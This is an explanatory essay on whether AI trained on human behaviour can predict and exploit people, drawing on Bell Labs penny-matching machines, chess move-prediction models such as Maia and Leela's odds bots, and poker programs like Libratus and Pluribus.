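# Can AI systems trained on human behaviour predict and exploit human decision-makers?

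## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A machine-learning system can use records of people's choices, such as chess moves, card bets, purchases, loan repayments and survey answers, to predict what someone will choose next. Advertisers and insurers made such predictions long before they had computers, but a program can make them faster, for far more people, and from more detail about each person. Many uses are harmless, such as keeping a shop in stock. The worrying use is exploitation, which means using a pattern in someone's behaviour to gain at their expense or to steer them towards an action the exploiter has chosen.

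The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known proponent of the strong form of the claim. In a speech at Davos (transcript on Spreaker), he warned that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict and manipulate their decisions, and eventually make decisions for them. In ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, a joint interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, Harari called this "hacking" a human being and conceded that nobody will ever do it perfectly. Harris put the claim more bluntly to a Canadian parliamentary committee (on record at openparliament.ca), saying that whoever knows more about another person's mind than that person does will win, as a magician does.

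The start-up Simile is building a commercial model from interviews, transaction records and behavioural research to forecast what customers will buy, according to Digital Watch's *AI startup raises $100m to predict human behaviour*. Bain Capital Ventures, an investor in Simile, reports in *The Human Layer of AI* that the company raised more than $200 million later in 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. This funding is evidence of demand, but only weak evidence that the model is accurate. Simile's founders acknowledge in *Announcing our $100M Series A* that people could use such simulators for manipulation.

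The strong form runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The average behaviour of a group is predictable.
2. The behaviour of one particular person is predictable.
3. Someone can turn the prediction into a gain.
4. All of this holds outside games and laboratory tasks.

Being able to predict how a group will behave doesn't always make it possible to predict what each member will do. An insurer knows roughly how many of its drivers will crash next year but has little idea which ones. Predicting a person's choice also doesn't always make it possible to exploit that choice. A friend may know exactly what you will order for dinner but have no way to make money from it.

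### Two machines at Bell Labs

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, researchers at Bell Laboratories in the United States, each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. In this game, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the only skill is guessing what the other player will choose. Bell Labs had a practical motive for the work. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger's 1956 paper on the larger machine, describes the project in its abstract as a step towards computers that adjust to the changing needs of telephone customers.

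*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes a software reconstruction of both designs. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations by three facts: whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter, from −3 to +3, of how often repeating would have won. It also recorded its last two results in each situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter; if it had won one, it followed the counter three times in four; and if it had lost both, it played at random.

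Shannon's version needed about half as many relays, the electrical components that served as memory. It tracked the same eight situations from the opponent's point of view. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints his list from the original memo. In one situation, the player loses, switches sides, and loses again. If the player had then switched again both of the last two times this happened, the machine bet on another switch. If the player had switched only one of those times, it chose at random. The machine stored two bits for each situation, or sixteen in all.

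This was enough to beat people. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, according to his paper, as cited in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is only 53.3%, but a machine playing at random would have won about 4,900, give or take 50, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Of the people who tried Shannon's machine, only Shannon himself could beat it, according to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014).

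Each machine was built on its designer's hunch that people trying to be random fall into habits after wins and losses. It started with no data about people and gathered it all from the opponent it was playing.

### What a slight edge is worth

In matching pennies, no machine can beat a player who chooses by tossing the coin. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy, but it does not exploit anyone either. Tian and his co-authors had 30 volunteers play 150 rounds against a program that modelled how many steps ahead each player was reasoning, and another 150 against a program that chose at random. The modelling program beat 27 of the 30, while the random program's average winnings stayed close to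 zero.

To win, a player has to abandon the coin toss for a best response, which is the action that earns most against a given prediction of what the other side will do. If you expect your opponent to show heads slightly more often than tails, and you win on a match, your best response is to show heads every time. But doing so makes you predictable too. Shannon saw this problem in his own machine. In a passage of the memo that appears in Math and Moneybags' *Electronic mind reader* (2009), he calculated that perfect play would beat it three to one. The player repeats a pattern twice, waits for the machine to predict it, and then breaks it. He added that it is extremely difficult to keep track of all the memory cells in one's head, which is presumably why his colleagues kept losing. The strongest poker programs avoid being exploited in this way by staying close to equilibrium.

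A modest predictive edge produces a more reliable gain over many rounds than in one. Suppose each round of matching pennies has a stake of 1, and a predictor is right 55% of the time. It gains an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 a round. Each round's result is either +1 or −1, so the standard deviation is much larger than the average gain, at √(1 − 0.10²), or about 1. Over *n* independent rounds, the expected total gain grows in proportion to *n*, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*.

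| Rounds | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | about 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | about 10 | about 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 31 | over 99.9% |

The predictor could easily still be behind after 100 rounds, but it almost certainly isn't after 1,000. Breazu and his co-authors saw the same pattern when they played the rebuilt Bell Labs machines against each other. Shannon's design trailed in three of ten games after 50 plays but led in all ten after 200.

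So a slight edge pays only when decisions repeat, and a forecaster predicting whether a head of state will go to war gets only one round. The fee for playing must also be low, since 0.10 a round would wipe out the whole profit. The thousand decisions can come from different people. A seller who is right 55% of the time about a thousand different customers collects the same total, provided the errors are independent. If one piece of news can change every customer's mind at once, the errors are not independent, and the favourable result in the last row of the table no longer applies.

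### Scoring a prediction

A percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline, the score of a simple rule such as always guessing the most common action. William Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes a 1937 radio stunt in which the Zenith Radio Company invited listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy and mail in their guesses. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist working on the show, realised that he could predict the guesses. When he later asked people to invent a sequence of five heads or tails, 78% of them started with heads. A program that predicted the first choice with 78% accuracy would therefore do no better than one that always guessed heads.

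Goodfellow's result is also a clear example of average prediction, which means predicting what people generally do. The popular patterns stayed much the same from one broadcast to the next, although any given listener might send in something different each week. He could therefore forecast the overall responses without knowing anything about individual listeners. Individual-level prediction is more demanding because it requires forecasting what a particular person will do.

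There is some evidence from rock-paper-scissors that the difference matters. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students play 300 rounds each for money. Their program ran several simple predictors, one based on the player's last choice, another on the last two, up to the last five or ten. Each round it used whichever had scored best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students, and the best predictor varied a great deal between them. When scored on the students' recorded choices, the four-choice predictor would have finished 107 points ahead of one student but only 11 ahead of another, against whom the ten-choice predictor would have done better.

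Their own table weakens the case for tailoring, however. For the eleven students with a full set of scores, the switching program averaged about 36 points, while the four-choice memory would have averaged about 48 if used on everybody. The comparison favours the four-choice memory because it was chosen in hindsight from ten candidates, but the result still suggests that most of the profit came from habits that many players shared.

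The other end of the scale is the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that people do not repeat their own choices exactly. If someone switches sides after two losses 60% of the time, and nothing observable distinguishes those occasions from the rest, then no model can do better than 60%. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking people the same questions twice. If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time on questions with two options, without remembering the earlier answers, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if the person is certain about some questions and chooses at random on the others, and 89% if the person leans equally strongly on all of them. A model that scores 75% is close to that ceiling, but it is barely an improvement if the baseline is 74%.

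### Beyond games

Games suited Shannon's machines because their rules provide "a sharply limited environment" with a clearly defined goal, as he wrote in *Computers and Automata* in 1953. Matching pennies is a bounded game, with fixed rules, a known list of possible actions and a clear outcome. Chess is one too, which helps to explain why programs can be so good at predicting a player's next move. In an open-ended setting, the rules, the relevant facts and the possible actions are not fixed in advance, so nobody can list everything a defendant, an employee or a foreign minister might do next year.

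The most persistent doubts about prediction in such settings come from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In 2019 lecture slides hosted by Princeton University, Narayanan classed predicting reoffending and job success as "fundamentally dubious", unlike face recognition, where he saw rapid progress. He argued mainly that, for social outcomes, AI is not substantially better than manual scoring with a few features. Status-Q's *How to detect AI snake oil* (2019) praises the slides but asks for more than one example. Narayanan was still doubtful in 2023, when he said in an interview, Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype*, that AI's ability to predict the future "is not improving". He was talking about the tools then available for judging possible criminals and job candidates.

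Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the fuller case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They collected 47 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future, and checked eight of the most consequential for seven flaws. They found the flaws to be widespread, though for some systems the evidence was partial or circumstantial. Several of the flaws directly affect whether a prediction leads to a gain. Acting on a forecast can change the outcome. For example, a judge who sets a higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending may increase that risk. The people in the training data may also differ from the people the system meets later. One pretrial tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, and some courts then used it in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common. People also learn to game a score, much as Shannon's ideal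 opponent would game his machine. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include Kapoor and Narayanan, generalise the first of these points, arguing that a prediction system in use is an intervention in people's lives, whatever its designers intended.

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that the critics have picked the wrong comparison, because the alternative to a flawed algorithm is a flawed person, and the algorithm usually does better. His argument is reasonable for a bank choosing between a loan officer and a model. It is less useful for testing whether AI has learned something about people that a two-line formula would miss, because the right baseline for that test is the formula.

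Neither side of this argument settles whether exploitation is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a prediction is accurate enough to justify denying someone bail or a job. An exploiter doesn't have to meet that standard. He can be wrong about 45% of his targets and still come out ahead, as long as there are enough of them and each mistake loses him little. If a simple formula predicts as well as a neural network, he can use the formula. A Bell Labs machine with sixteen bits of memory predicted people well enough to exploit them.

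The deeper disagreement is about where the noise ceiling lies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions. Computers easily beat people at chess because speed of calculation matters there, but in many other areas, they think, much of the error is irreducible and skilled people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. Forecasting tournaments can test the first by scoring people and programs on the same questions. The second is much harder to test, because in a fair experiment the subjects would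 have to lose something they really wanted to keep.

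## Chess: predicting a player's next move

Chess provides far more data for training a predictor than matching pennies does. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its users' games with every move, the time left on each clock and the players' ratings. Ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, averaged about 1,500 on Lichess in 2020. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Any position in the archive can be used to test a predictor, because the archive records the move the person actually played.

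Researchers score a predictor by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its top prediction is the move the person played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) reports the best result across players of all strengths, 57.1%, for a network called Maia-3.

### Learning what people play

A move predictor is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes a position and the players' ratings and outputs a probability for every legal move. During training, another program gives it positions from recorded games and calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move the person played. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 50% and 3.0 if *p* is 5%. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. Over billions of positions, the network's probabilities approach how often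 players of each rating choose each move.

This procedure rewards predicting the move a player makes, even if the move is bad. If most players rated 1,200 fall into a certain trap, the network lowers its penalty by predicting that they will.

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, instead searches possible continuations for the move that does best against the strongest replies. Chess players had long felt that a weakened engine doesn't play like a weak person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this by limiting fifteen versions of Stockfish to different search depths and comparing their moves with those of people at various ratings. A shallower search made the engine easier to beat, but the strongest versions were nearly always the best predictors, even of weak players' moves. A shallow engine misses whatever lies beyond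 its search depth, whereas a beginner may miss a piece that is already under attack.

The researchers also tested versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, from earlier in its training. Leela matched more human moves than the depth-limited Stockfish. But each version was about equally accurate for players of every rating, so the early, weak versions didn't model weak players in particular either.

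Maia adapted Leela's design but learned from human games instead of self-play, and it predicted moves without any search. It had nine copies, one trained for each band of 100 rating points from 1,100 upwards, and each copy was most accurate for players near its own band. In 2024, Maia-2 replaced the nine copies with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a system built like a language model, with moves in place of words. It predicts each move from the whole game so far. It also estimates how long a player will think, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with the real times. Allie resigned in 86% of the positions where the person had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on.

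### Maia-3 and its rivals

Monroe and his co-authors trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all ratings had equal weight. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for all their moves. For each of the 64 squares, the network receives a list of numbers recording which piece is there now and which was there in each of the previous seven positions. It also receives the player's rating as a mixture of two learned codes, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5,000, so a rating of 1,500 is 70% the first code and 30% the second. The network then scores every pair of starting and destination squares and converts the scores into move probabilities. It has 79 million parameters, which is small for a modern network, and training took about a week on eight graphics processors.

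The scores below all come from the same 884,049 positions, which Zhang's team had sampled from blitz games of 2022 to test Allie.

| Model | Year | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Maia, copy nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |

Unlike the other models in the table, GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not intend for chess, yet it still did better than both early Maias. Zhang et al. could not run the same test on OpenAI's newer chat models, because their method relied on the model continuing a written game record. The table therefore does not show how a language model from 2026 would do.

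A typical position has thirty or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time. An ordinary chess engine, which doesn't try to imitate people, is a harder baseline to beat. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of close to 4 percentage points between the first Maia and ordinary engines. Much of any model's score presumably comes from positions where the natural move is also the good one, and predicting those moves requires little knowledge of people.

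In their test, Zhang's team also left out the first five moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Leaving out the hurried moves almost certainly raises the score, because they are more random. The effect of leaving out the openings is less clear. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors found early moves easier to predict, because the same positions keep coming up. Tarun Kumar S (2026) found the opposite with a model called Otter, which correctly predicted 52.1% of the first five moves by each side and 62.5% of endgame moves. By his counts, leaving out those early moves would raise Otter's overall score from 55.2% to about 55.8%.

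Otter came out in August 2026, three months after Maia-3, and its published score is no higher. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Otter's 55.2% comes from slower games with the openings and time scrambles left in. Kumar compares Otter only with the published score for Maia-2. His more useful result is how much each input improved the score. Otter scored 47.6% with the board and ratings alone, 52.9% with the last twenty moves added, and 55.2% with the clock added as well. Some of the gain from move history may reflect a weak starting point, since Maia-2 had reached about 53% without any history. In a small version of Maia-3, the seven earlier positions added only 1.4 points.

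One system uses a chess engine to predict moves more accurately than Maia-3, but only for the strongest players, whose calculation comes closest to an engine's. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the sixteen moves that Maia-3 rates likeliest, has the engine Stockfish evaluate each one, and trains a small network to adjust the probabilities. In blitz games by players rated over 3,000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2,500 and 2,800 it rose by at most 0.2 percentage points, and below 2,500, where the system runs without Stockfish's evaluations, it performed about the same as Maia-3. Accuracy improved most where the move Maia-3 rated likeliest was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

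Carlson also found that, before he filtered the data, engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules accounted for between 76% and 98% of the decisions in his sets of players rated over 3,000. A model trained on those games would have learned largely to imitate computers.

Monroe and colleagues attribute Maia-3's small lead over Allie to the noise ceiling. For weaker players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, and bigger networks hardly improve it. But for very strong players, Maia-3 beat the version of Allie without search by up to 5 points. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Several networks could also level off at the same point because they all lack the same information. For example, Maia-3's input doesn't include clock times, and Otter's results suggest that the clock matters even for beginners. Showing people the same positions twice would be a better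 test of the ceiling.

### Five moves in a row

A plan in chess often depends on several replies, so the accuracy on a single move overstates how far ahead anyone can see. If errors are independent, the chance of predicting five of a player's moves in a row at 57.1% each is

0.571⁵ ≈ 0.061,

or about 6%. For ten moves it is about 0.4%, or one in 270. The first Maia, at 51.6%, would get five in a row 3.7% of the time. Six years of progress have therefore taken a five-move forecast from one success in 27 attempts to one in about 16.

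Errors in predicting chess moves are not independent, because easily predicted moves come in clusters. During a series of exchanges, for example, each player may have only one sensible recapture on each turn. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in half of all five-move stretches and 24.2% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 57.1%, but its chance of predicting all five moves is about 30%. The true figure for Maia-3 is therefore probably above the 6% that independence implies. However, nearly all the extra successes come from stretches where the player had little choice, and those are the least useful to predict.

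A forecaster can do better by keeping several candidates for each move. The person's actual move is among Otter's five most likely moves 91% of the time. By the same arithmetic, all of the next five moves would be on its lists about 62% of the time. Five candidates at each of five turns make 3,125 possible sequences, which is too many for a human player to prepare for, but a chess engine searches far more than that in a second.

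### One player's habits

These models predict what a typical player of a given rating would do. To predict individuals' moves, McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned Maia for each of 400 people, which means they took a copy of the trained model and trained it further on that person's games. On average, a personal model was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general Maia for that player, but the gain depended heavily on how much the person had played.

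| Games by the player | Nearest general Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorised chance patterns in a small sample. It began to help at 5,000 games, with a gain of under 2 points, and the full 4-point gain took 20,000 games. At five minutes a side, 5,000 games can take over 800 hours to play, and few people leave such a long record of any other kind of decision.

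Maia4All greatly reduces the number of games needed from the target player. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that 20 are enough. The system first learns the styles of a set of prototype players, then works out which of them the target resembles and adjusts that starting point using the target's own games. It still needs a large archive of other people's games, with about 2,500 for each prototype player, according to Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*.

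Models have proved harder to personalise to elite players. Sogliuzzo and his co-authors fitted Maia-2 to sixteen leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. It rose by 1.4 percentage points for Alexander Alekhine and fell very slightly for José Raúl Capablanca. The gain may have been small because the researchers adjusted only a short code for each player, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and because they applied a model of online games to tournament games from other eras. The change of games probably caused covariate shift, in which a model loses accuracy on situations unlike those in its training data.

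The researchers argue that matching exact moves is the wrong test of style. When they added a search, accuracy fell to 26.3%, but by their own measure the overall pattern of play became more like the player's. They concede that the measure itself could account for some of this. Their objection matters little for exploitation, because a trap works only if the opponent makes the particular mistake it was built around.

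Carlson's results suggest that knowing who the player is adds little once the general model is good. His system gives each player a code of 32 numbers, which starts to improve predictions after about 60 of the player's decisions, or roughly two games. For players rated over 3,000, the code adds only 0.2 points of accuracy. It helps most with low-rated players, reducing the prediction penalty by 1.4% for those rated 1,000 to 1,250 but by only 0.3% for those just under 2,500. Carlson's method is a much smaller adjustment than retraining a whole network on 20,000 games, so its small gain doesn't refute the earlier one. Still, some of what counted as personal style in 2022 may have been information that newer models get from the ratings and the preceding moves.

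### Recognising a player from the moves

The small gain in accuracy from personalising a model is enough to tell players apart. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors ran all 400 personal models on sets of anonymous games and attributed each set to the player whose model predicted the moves best. They were right 98% of the time with 100 games and 86% with ten, against 0.25% for a random guess. Much of this accuracy came from players' favourite openings. With ten games, it fell to 47% when they dropped the first five moves by each side, and to 11% when they dropped the first fifteen.

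The researchers could identify players from their mistakes at least as well as from their good moves. Using only moves that reduced the player's winning chances by more than 10%, they named the right person 99% of the time. Mistakes differ more between players than good moves do, because a good move is often one that many people would find.

Such a modest edge works so well because it adds up over many moves, just as a slight edge became profitable over many rounds of matching pennies. Suppose 100 games supply 3,000 moves. A model that predicts its own player's moves correctly 55% of the time gets 1,650 right, while a model of another player, at 50%, gets 1,500. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 39, so the right model's average lead of 150 is nearly four standard deviations. Any one of the other models would outscore it about once in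 19,000 attempts. With 399 other models, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%.

McIlroy-Young and his co-authors also derive a more cautious guarantee. The number of moves *m* is sufficient if

*m* > (24/ε²) × [ln *n* + ln(1/δ)],

where *n* is the number of candidates, δ is the acceptable risk of error and ε is the relative advantage of a model on its own player. For 400 candidates, a 10% risk and an advantage of 0.1, this comes to just under 20,000 moves. In practice, far fewer were enough.

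The danger is mainly to privacy, since a player who opens a second account under a false name may still be recognisable. The danger during a game is much smaller, because the same models that almost always identified their player were still wrong about more than 40% of that player's moves.

### Winning from a lost position

Predicting an opponent's moves does not by itself win games, because a program must also find the best response to them. Zhang's team had Allie and the first Maia play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. When Allie chose each move with the probability that a player of its opponent's rating would play it, it was roughly level with players rated below 2,100, as expected of an imitator, but scored 11% against those above 2,400.

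A chess engine doesn't need a model of its opponent to win a normal game. Leela and Stockfish beat even the best human players by playing good moves, and Leela reached that level without studying human games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues similarly argue that cheats gain more from knowing the best move than from knowing what the opponent will do next. They do note one way to use such a model against a particular person, which is to practise on it before the real game.

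In an odds game, the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen, and would usually lose against perfect play. Looking for the best move against the strongest reply then does little more than delay defeat, so the engine has to rely on its opponent's mistakes.

Suppose a quiet move gives the engine a 10% chance of winning however the opponent replies. A trap gives it a 50% chance if the opponent replies wrongly but 2% if the opponent replies correctly. An engine that assumes the best reply compares 10% with 2% and plays the quiet move. An engine that models human play compares 10% with 0.50*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of a wrong reply. The trap is better whenever *q* is more than one in six.

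The model therefore doesn't have to predict the reply correctly. If *q* is 30%, its top prediction may well be that the opponent will answer correctly, but the trap still raises the engine's chances from 10% to about 16%. This makes move-matching accuracy a poor guide to how well a model can exploit people. Kumar notes that Otter, like its predecessors, rarely predicts blunders, because at any given moment a sensible move is more likely. To exploit people, a model needs a good estimate of how likely a blunder is, even if that estimate never exceeds 50%.

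Volunteers on the Leela project have built engines that work this way. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs, known as odds bots, on his home computers, describes their development in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum discussion from December 2025. For the first year, the bots were ordinary Leela with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. The team then began to train special networks, using human games indirectly. A version of Leela plays hundreds of thousands of games a piece down against networks that other people had trained to imitate human players, including Maia 1900 and Maia 2200. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how a human plays with the other, and the search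 can "look for moves that humans likely miss".

A normal search eventually abandons its own traps, because it tries the opponent's possible replies and returns more and more often to whichever works best for the opponent, until it finds the answer to the trap. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes the solution now used in the Lichess bots. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the probabilities of the replies and draws later replies in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes at a human rate, however long the search runs. Kaufman says that this made the bots much stronger.

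With the resulting style, Leela is "constantly trying to exploit human play", according to a blog post on Lichess. The post gives the example of a knight retreat that is objectively poor but avoids an exchange. Exchanges help the side with more pieces because they leave fewer complications.

The first strong result against a grandmaster came in 2024. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a specially trained Leela beat Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, while starting every game without one of its knights. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same odds and speed. In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, drew a match of one-minute games in which Leela started without its queen. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) reports that he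 then lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5.

Giving the human more time reduces Leela's advantage but doesn't remove it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with prize money in which people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Against titled players it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3. In all five losses, its opponent had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which measures how close a player's moves come to an engine's choices. Leela's results corresponded to a rating of about 2,320, compared with 2,909 in blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. People play worse at blitz against any opponent, by around 500 points on the usual estimate, so most of the gap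 is not specific to odds play.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from human data. Kaufman reports that the special networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone, but they also had practice playing a piece down, which ordinary Leela lacked. A fair test would train one network against human imitators and another against an artificially weakened engine, then have both play people. Without that comparison, the results show only that a very strong engine can exploit human error from a losing position, and that its makers found models of people useful in building it.

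The bots exploit average human behaviour, and their training does not target individual opponents. They had played over a million games by December 2025. Nakamura lost to a program that had learned the weaknesses of human players in general. Similarly, most of the profit in the rock-paper-scissors experiment came from habits that many players shared.

People can also learn from a bot's fixed model of them. When the bots are far behind, they tend to allow a draw by repetition because they play as if their opponent were strong enough to hold them to a draw, and weaker players often accept the draw. The five people who won at rook odds in Jerusalem did so by steering the game into simpler endings.

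Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which a bot gave up its queen for one knight. The bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. The organisers then allowed an extra second a move, and more than 400 further games followed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of the bot, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that practising against the queen-odds bots had helped him a good deal.

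## Poker and Diplomacy: when winning needs a model of people

The chess odds bots needed a model of human error because they began each game in a losing position. In poker both sides start even, and the two best-known programs beat professionals without any model of people. Playing without such a model worked badly among human players in the board game Diplomacy, where the successful programs learned from records of human games.

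### Beating professionals without studying them

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and bets in up to four rounds. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played the two-player version against four professionals in January 2017. The match lasted 120,000 hands, according to Fortune (2019). The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open the betting, was $100. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, or nearly $1.8 million in chips over the match.

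The professionals lost despite having unusually good information about their opponent. At the end of each day, the researchers gave them a log of every hand the program had held, as Brown recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game. It computed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, with no data from human games (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). This took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During a match, Pluribus refined the strategy by searching ahead from the current hand.

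The researchers tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over twelve days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen, who shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds a hand. If each chip were worth a dollar, that would be about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, according to Facebook AI. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand.

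Luck has a large effect on poker results, even after statistical correction. A program with no advantage would do as well as Pluribus about once in 36 attempts in the first format and about once in 71 in the second. The two results together are convincing, though either alone would leave some doubt.

### How regret minimisation works

Both programs used forms of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method of self-play that starts with random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the program plays rock and its copy plays paper, so the program loses 1 point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1 point, so the program records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, it plays paper with probability one-third and scissors with probability two-thirds. The copy adjusts in a similar way, which creates new regrets. The two strategies may cycle forever,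 but their averages over all rounds approach one-third for each choice, which is the equilibrium strategy.

The average strategies approach an equilibrium because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Once it is at most ε for both players, neither could have earned more than ε extra a round by sticking to any single choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can then gain more than 2ε a round by deviating from the average strategies. In the simplest version of the method, the bound on ε falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

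Poker requires more calculation. After each simulated hand, Pluribus reviews one player's decisions and calculates how each alternative would have turned out, including the later decisions it would have led to. It can do this because it knows the strategies of all the simulated players. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats similar hands as identical and considers at most fourteen bet sizes at a time. With more than two players, the method is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its match results.

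An equilibrium strategy can make money in poker, unlike in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, because many mistakes, such as paying to stay in with a hopeless hand, lose money against it. The program doesn't have to know which mistakes its opponents will make. Pluribus did not know who its opponents were and never adapted to how they played. Beating people at poker is therefore not evidence that a program can predict them.

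Libratus's most famous habit was betting far more than the pot, sometimes around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Brown remembers professionals agonising for five minutes over whether to call. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations, but Libratus computed its strategy by self-play and had no data on what people expected. Overnight, it used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, but it did not look for weaknesses in theirs. The huge bets probably worked so well because they were sound and unfamiliar. Professionals have since adopted them, and many now train with poker programs.

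For the later betting rounds, Libratus calculated a new strategy during the hand and recalculated it after every bet by its opponent, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). An opponent therefore couldn't confuse it simply by betting an unusual amount.

### The price of exploiting an opponent

A program could win more against a weak player by exploiting that player's habits. For example, it could estimate how often the player folds to a large bet, and bluff more if the player folds too often. But to tell a player who folds 60% of the time from one who folds 50%, with a margin of two standard errors, the program must see the same situation about 100 times. That takes about 5,000 hands if the situation comes up once in 50. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing techniques for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human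 ability except in small games.

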